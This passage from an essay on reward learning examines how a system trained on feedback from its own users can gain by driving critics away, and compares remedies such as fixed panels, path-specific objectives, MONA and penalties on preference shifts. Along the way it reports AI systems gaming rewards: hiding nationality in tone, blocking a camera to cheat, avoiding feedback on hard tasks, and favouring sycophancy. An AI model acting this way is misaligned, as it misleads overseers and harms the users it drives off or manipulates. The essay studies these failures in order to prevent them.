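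This protects minorities better than a rule that always lets the majority win, because a group that shrinks from 40% to 30% still keeps a guaranteed 30%. But if developers measure shares in the current pool, the system can change those guarantees by recruiting fans, losing critics or otherwise changing the mix of users. Taking the shares from an outside source, such as a census, would remove the reward for changing a group's size, though here too the system could gain by changing which members of each group respond.

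### Learning whose judgement to trust

Developers might instead give more weight to people whose past judgements proved accurate. Hao and Duan multiply each labeller's weight after every round by

1 − α × (average squared error),

where the error is the gap between the probability that the labeller gave and what customers then preferred (1 or 0). They prove that honest reporting is each labeller's best strategy, and that the average shortfall compared with the best labeller shrinks to zero over time. With simple averages or medians it doesn't. Their simulations agree, but they generated both the labellers' preferences and the customers' choices at random.

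This method is vulnerable to changes in the pool of customers because it measures labellers' accuracy against customers' preferences. Suppose one labeller always says that customers have a 70% chance of preferring the sports page, and another says 30%. If customers are evenly split, both labellers have an expected squared error of 0.29 and keep equal weights. If local readers leave until 70% of customers prefer sport, the expected errors become 0.21 and 0.37. With the step size that Hao and Duan recommend for five labellers and 100 rounds (α of about 0.12), the first labeller ends up with about seven times the weight of the second, even though neither has left or changed their mind. Driving off critical customers therefore also reduces the influence of the labellers who agree with them.

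A related method learns how to combine people's ratings by testing the result against a wider group. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes. They used the answers of up to 20 workers to predict how the other 19 had answered. A trained model matched the accuracy of an adjusted average with 44% fewer people on a five-point scale and 54% fewer on an eleven-point scale. The model had almost no advantage when answers were yes or no.

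If a news app had trained such a model on ratings from a broad group, it could keep predicting the whole group's views after some critics stopped rating, based on remaining users whose ratings had tracked the critics' ratings. This would reduce the reward for driving those critics away. The predictions would become less reliable as tastes changed, and they would fail if the app also lost those remaining users.

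### How the methods compare

The table shows when each move can raise the reward for what a system already does.

| Method | Recruit a new kind of fan | Drive off critics | Duplicate a type | Shift the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Majority rules and medians | Helps if it tips the balance | Helps if it tips the balance | Helps if it tips the balance | Helps if it tips the balance |
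| MaxMin-RLHF with known groups | No gain | Large gain if the worst-off group disappears | No gain | No gain while every group remains |
| Personal rewards, then averaged | Helps if they score above average | Helps if they score below average | Helps if the type scores above average | Helps |
| Random choice of person, or proportional shares | Helps in proportion | Helps in proportion | Helps in proportion | Helps in proportion |
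| Near-duplicate weights applied to people | One recruit can help a lot | Helps once no similar critic remains | Almost no gain | Almost no gain while every type remains |
| Accuracy weights | Helps | Helps, and also discredits similar labellers | Helps | Helps |

None of these rules removes the reward for driving off critics, because each combines the views of whoever supplies data. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that their labellers represent the population, Wojtowicz and colleagues start with a fixed number of people, and the survey by Halpern and colleagues treats annotators as a sample from a given population. Under these assumptions, a change in the data means that developers have learned more about what people want, but that interpretation can be wrong if the system caused the change.

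In 2026, some researchers modelled pools of users that respond to a system. Narang and colleagues studied users who choose between competing services, and *Stay or Stray* studied listeners who leave a music recommender. But both concern how well a system predicts or serves its users, not how to combine conflicting comparisons into one reward. Comparing the rules in the table properly would need a model in which the learned reward shapes the system's behaviour, that behaviour affects who stays, and the reward is then refitted to the people who remain.

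## Can training be arranged so that changing the pool earns nothing?

Developers can change what the system earns when the pool changes, instead of looking for a better way to combine people's judgements. They can't stop the news app's front page from affecting who reads it, but they can score the app on people it didn't select, compute its score as if its readers had never changed, or give it no credit for later results.

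### A panel chosen before launch

The most direct of these remedies is a reference pool. Before launch, the developers choose a panel at random. Anyone can use the app and rate it, but only the panel's scores count towards the reward. The developers always divide the panel's total score by its original size, so they need a score for any member who stops answering.

Suppose the panel is the news app's usual five readers, whose average is 0.4, and the reader at −2 leaves.

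| How the developers treat her silence | Score after she leaves | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average the members who still answer | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Count silence as 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Estimate her score at −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Estimate her score at −2 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the estimate is half a point too high, the app still gains when she leaves, but only a sixth as much as it would with a plain average. If the estimate is too low, the app loses when she leaves, which gives it an incentive to keep her.

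The best way to estimate the score of a reader who has deleted the app is to ask her. Developers could pay panel members to keep rating sample front pages after they leave. But someone who looks at a few pages a month for a fee may judge them differently from someone who reads the app every morning.

If someone who leaves the panel won't give a score, the developers have to predict it, and the system can exploit the prediction. Suppose a larger panel includes 100 local readers, half of whom give a score of −2 and half a score of 0, for an average of −1. If the harsher half leaves and the developers predict their scores from those of the local readers who stayed, the group's average rises to 0. The system gains as much as it would if the developers had averaged only the scores of the local readers who stayed.

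Her own past ratings are a safer guide, but they go out of date. If the app later improves its local news and she would now give it 0, an estimate of −2 based on her old ratings gives the app no credit for the improvement. A reward model trained on her ratings could score new front pages, but the system may learn to produce pages that the model overrates, and she no longer gives ratings that could correct the model.

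The app must also be unable to tell who is on the panel. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to recognise a 2% minority of users and treat them differently. An app that could recognise panel members could serve them well and neglect everyone else. A panel also doesn't stop the app from changing its members' views through persuasion.

### Newcomers, replacements and who belongs

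If the panel includes only existing readers, the app earns no credit for attracting new ones through good service. The developers can fix this by drawing the panel from everyone who might use the app. Suppose they pick 1,000 residents of a city. The 200 who use the app give it an average score of +1, and the other 800 count as 0, so the panel's average is 0.2. If better local coverage leads another 100 people on the panel to start using the app, and each gives it +0.5, the average rises to 0.25. Football fans who install the app in other cities don't affect the average, because they aren't on the panel.

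This works only if zero means that the app makes no difference to someone. A member who deletes an app that was harming her then moves from −2 to 0, and the score should rise. But if someone gives the app −2 as a complaint while still finding it useful, driving her away would also raise the score, even though the app was helping her. Developers would therefore need to ask members how having the app compares with not having it.

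Panels also become outdated as people's tastes and circumstances change, so the developers might replace the longest-serving fifth each year. Suppose critics make up 20% of readers and of the panel, and the app drives all of them away. If replacements come from the app's current readers, the critics' share of the panel falls to 16% after one year and to zero after five, so the app still gains from driving them away, but more slowly. To avoid this, the developers can draw replacements from a list that the app doesn't affect, such as a register of addresses.

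A small panel also gives noisy estimates. If people's scores vary as much as those of the five readers, the average score from 1,000 randomly chosen people has a standard error of about 0.04. That is precise enough to catch a bad release, but not to reward many small improvements. Developers could train on everybody's ratings and use the panel only as a check, but the incentive to change the pool would then remain in training.

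Finally, a lottery can be a fair way to choose people from a population, but someone has to decide who belongs to that population. For the news app, it could be subscribers, all residents of the city, or everyone affected by the app's influence on local politics, and the app gains nothing by serving anyone left out.

### Scoring the app as if its readers hadn't changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as people's political views. They call these parts "delicate", and propose rewarding a system only for effects that don't pass through them. If the news app's pool is delicate, *a* is the selection of stories it chooses, and *ā* is a default selection, the reward changes from

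score(*a*, pool under *a*)

to

score(*a*, pool under *ā*).

In the earlier example, the selection that repels the reader at −2 earns 0.2 on the first day and 1.0 on the second, while the ordinary selection earns 0.4 on each day. If the ordinary selection is the default, the path-specific reward for the second day is calculated as if that reader were still present, which gives 0.4 instead of 1.0. The repellent selection then earns 0.6 in total and the ordinary one 0.8, so the system chooses the ordinary one.

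The developers have to work out what the pool would have been if the system had not changed it. They can simulate readers under a default policy, such as a front page chosen by an editor. They can assume a normal rate of turnover, much as Spotify's podcast recommender treats each user's chance of leaving as fixed. Or they can freeze the pool as it is, as with a fixed panel.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt first tested the idea on a simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path.

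When the researchers made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, which was now open. Similarly, a news app whose baseline is reset to its current readers every month would have no incentive to drive critics away, but it would adapt to their absence if they left, which is how a pool drifts under repeated retraining.

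They then used the simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, with users' interests as the delicate part. All three kinds of baseline reduced the change in interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. (Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had proposed, slowed the change at first but led to more of it by the end.)

However, the mix of users changed about as fast as before. The researchers had deliberately let the recommender influence users' loyalty, because they consider it fine to build loyalty through good service. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method reduces persuasion, but it doesn't test whether the method can protect a pool. Developers could treat loyalty as delicate too, but the recommender would then get no credit for loyalty it had earned.

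Even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's side effects are unlikely to be harmful. A system doesn't meet that condition if its pool loses minorities whenever developers retrain it on the remaining users.

The method also needs a causal model of how users respond. For effects that take more than one step, developers can't learn from experiments alone what would have happened if the effect had passed along some causal paths and not others, so they have to rely on simulation or further assumptions. They can observe who uses an app more easily than they can observe what people believe, but they still need scores for users who have left.

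### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what they should want while acting on it. In its main example, a child doesn't know whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. The child asks one parent, and the answer determines which career is rewarded. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask.

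A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it should expect to end up with, averaged over the possible answers, and unriggable otherwise. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. For example, suppose an agent learns its reward function by asking one of two parents. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals what they both think.

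An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable process can still reward the wrong behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is meant to be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards. There is still a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the program is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

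Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any such process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent told to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to pursue the goal that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. The equivalent for the news app is to score it by what readers would have said if it had never launched.

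The researchers compared this "counterfactual" learner with an ordinary one in a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct, and each learner knew how likely each parent was to give each answer.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner, by its own count | Ordinary learner, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner |
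|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner walks to the mother for an answer it could already predict. In the second, both parents would say "doctor", so it asks nobody, stays officially undecided and takes the money for half credit. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer. The counterfactual learner does better partly by definition, since it follows the parent the researchers used as the standard. But the second case shows why a learner might avoid feedback, as Composer did when it made invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

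A riggable learner may accept a result that is worse by every standard it is considering. If asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Similarly, a news app could make its front page worse for every reader in order to change which readers judge it.

Removing the incentive to change the pool makes training less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Developers would therefore have to decide in advance how to replace panel members and how to score missing feedback. If they revise those rules in response to complaints, the system may gain by affecting who complains.

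Another proposal is to make feedback more valuable to the system than silence. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, imagines two people who each have an AI system making vaccines. One system can poison the other person, which stops that person's feedback and changes what the other system learns to make. Ward suggests making systems assume that all people have similar values, so that each person's feedback is informative about everyone. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this solution could only be temporary, because a system that has learned all it can from someone no longer loses anything by silencing them. The assumption is also least accurate for a critic whose tastes differ from everyone else's.

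### Approval from someone who can look ahead

Myopic training removes the reward for changing tomorrow's pool, but it also removes the reward for useful plans that take time. Farquhar and colleagues try to keep the plans with MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system is trained at each step on

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Actual later rewards don't count. In the news app, an editor could score each morning's selection by how well it is likely to serve readers over the coming months. If critics then left, the app's earlier choices would earn nothing for the better ratings that followed.

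Besides the programming test, Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on simulated loan decisions. A language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model signalled nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and it scored about as well as was possible without knowing nationality.

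The hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model make the final decision and scored the rewriting step by the result. An editor who based approval on how ratings had changed a month later would make the same mistake, because the app would then get credit when critics left.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a trained model as the overseer. In the test, a small game, an agent pushes a box into a hole in view of a camera, and can cheat by blocking the camera and scoring twice. In data released with the original study, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. With MONA and an ideal overseer, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best trained overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.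 Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so it may have avoided cheating mainly because it had learned very little.

MONA gives up effective strategies when the overseer can't see their value. An editor who didn't expect local readers to enjoy long investigations would never approve them, and the app wouldn't learn from the readers that they do enjoy them. The system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer, and MONA doesn't prevent harmful actions that are rewarded immediately. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which a short-sighted recommender always chooses because it gets more clicks today, even though it loses users' trust later.

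Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would first improve monitoring. They intend it for systems whose plans people can't evaluate. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), which describes the work of Google DeepMind's safety team, still presents the method this way. It says that MONA removes the incentive for harmful multi-step plans, even ones the overseer couldn't detect, while the agent can still gain from long plans whose benefits the overseer can foresee.

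### Penalties for changing people

Developers can also leave the incentive in place and charge the system for the changes it causes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a simulated recommender to maximise the sum of three scores for the items users chose:

- their value to users with the tastes they have now
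- their value by the tastes users had at the start
- their value by the tastes users would have developed with a random recommender.

The researchers used the random recommender to approximate how people would have changed anyway. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the three scores were 7.49, −0.08 and −1.09, because the recommender moved users towards tastes that were easy to satisfy. With the penalty, they were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The total rose from 6.33 to 16.05, as expected, since the penalised recommender was trained to raise it. The first score, which measures engagement, fell by 30%. The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so the loss of engagement in a real system could be larger or smaller.

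Nobody in the simulation could leave, but a developer could penalise changes to a pool in the same way, by comparing the current mix of users with the mix expected under a baseline. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes strict limits, one on the total amount by which a system may shift people's preferences relative to a baseline and one on the shift in any single step. A system could still use all of the shift these limits allow to drive off critics.

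Penalizing or limiting changes to the pool is also different from removing the incentive to change it. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them, and that the first is often better. If the news app loses points whenever its pool departs from the baseline, it gains by stopping readers from leaving, including a reader who has learned all she wanted to know. A path-specific objective gives the app no incentive to make her leave or stay.

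### Every baseline has a cost

Panels, path-specific objectives and penalties all need a baseline. Carroll, Foote and colleagues later compared eight ways to judge a system whose users' preferences change, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious. Their examples concern one person over time, but similar problems arise with pools of people who give feedback.

Judging an AI system by people's original preferences can lock those preferences in. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when training starts, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him believing them, and to convert him again if he changes his mind. Using original preferences can also lead people to outcomes they hate. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will be miserable once he becomes one. An assistant that serves his original goal encourages him to do it anyway. Similarly,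 a news app that is always judged by its launch audience's preferences keeps serving early adopters after most readers want something else.

A baseline that includes the changes that would have happened without the system avoids some of this lock-in, but it treats those changes as acceptable. If local readers would have drifted away from any news app, this one is allowed to lose them too. A stricter rule that the pool must match the baseline exactly could rule out a Spanish edition, because it would attract people who wouldn't otherwise have come.

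The most cautious option is to allow only policies that every possible version of the person would prefer to inaction. In several examples, including Bob's, this rule leaves inaction as the only choice. Applied to a pool, the rule would let any group of potential users veto a change that everyone else wanted.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues doubt that there is one correct answer, but they think acceptable compromises are possible, since people help one another without a theory that settles the question. Changes to the pool may be somewhat easier to handle than changes to people's minds, because developers can often interview a reader who has left, which they can't do with a person's earlier self.

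### When the company does the selecting

All these remedies apply to training, and a company can restore the incentive when it chooses which version to release. The news app's developers might train every version on a fixed panel, but if managers then release the version with the highest average rating from active users, they will favour versions that happened to lose critics, much as population-based training did.

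If managers instead keep whichever version has the most users, a version does worse if it loses critics, but better if it recruits or retains people by any means. According to The Decoder, OpenAI approved the sycophantic version of GPT-4o after a trial in which users came back more often.

Companies can't ignore growth, because users bring in revenue. They could require each new version to do at least as well on the panel as the old one, then choose by growth among those that pass. This limits the damage, although choosing by growth still favours any harmful version that passes. A company that takes this precaution may also lose users to competitors that don't.

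### What developers could log and publish

Suppose 2,000 of the news app's 10,000 readers are critics who each score it −2, and the other 8,000 each score it +1. The developers randomly assign some readers to a new version, and the table shows what would happen if all 10,000 used each version. Readers who stay don't change their scores.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Critics who leave | 200 | 600 |
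| Other readers who leave | 800 | 400 |
| All readers who leave | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average score of those who stay | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Retention is 90% in both cases and the average has gone up, so the new version looks better. Only the first two rows show that it is losing critics three times as fast. To make such changes visible, a developer could publish the following for each release:

- how many people joined, left, or kept using the product but stopped giving feedback, with those already in the pool grouped by their score before the release
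- what newcomers think of the product, separately from existing users
- the change in score among people who rated both versions
- the share of interactions that produced a score, by type of task
- results on a stable panel, with its response rate and the share of scores that the developers estimated.

The fourth item would help catch selective elicitation, such as when a coding agent avoids feedback on hard tasks. The last item matters because a panel with many estimated scores depends heavily on how those scores are estimated.

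The earlier scores have to come from before the release, or the new version could affect who counts as a critic. Even then, some people gave low scores because they were having a bad week, and critics leave most products faster than fans do. Developers therefore need to keep a random group of users on the old version and compare who leaves each version. A difference would show that the new version had changed who leaves, but not whether training had rewarded it for doing so.

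Developers could also look for problems before a release. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 simulated user histories to predict how tastes would change under a recommender that wasn't in the data. The predictions resembled what happened in the simulation, although the model relied on an assumption about how users choose between items. A developer with years of real logs could try to use the same approach to forecast user departures, grouped by past score, and publish the forecast next to the result.
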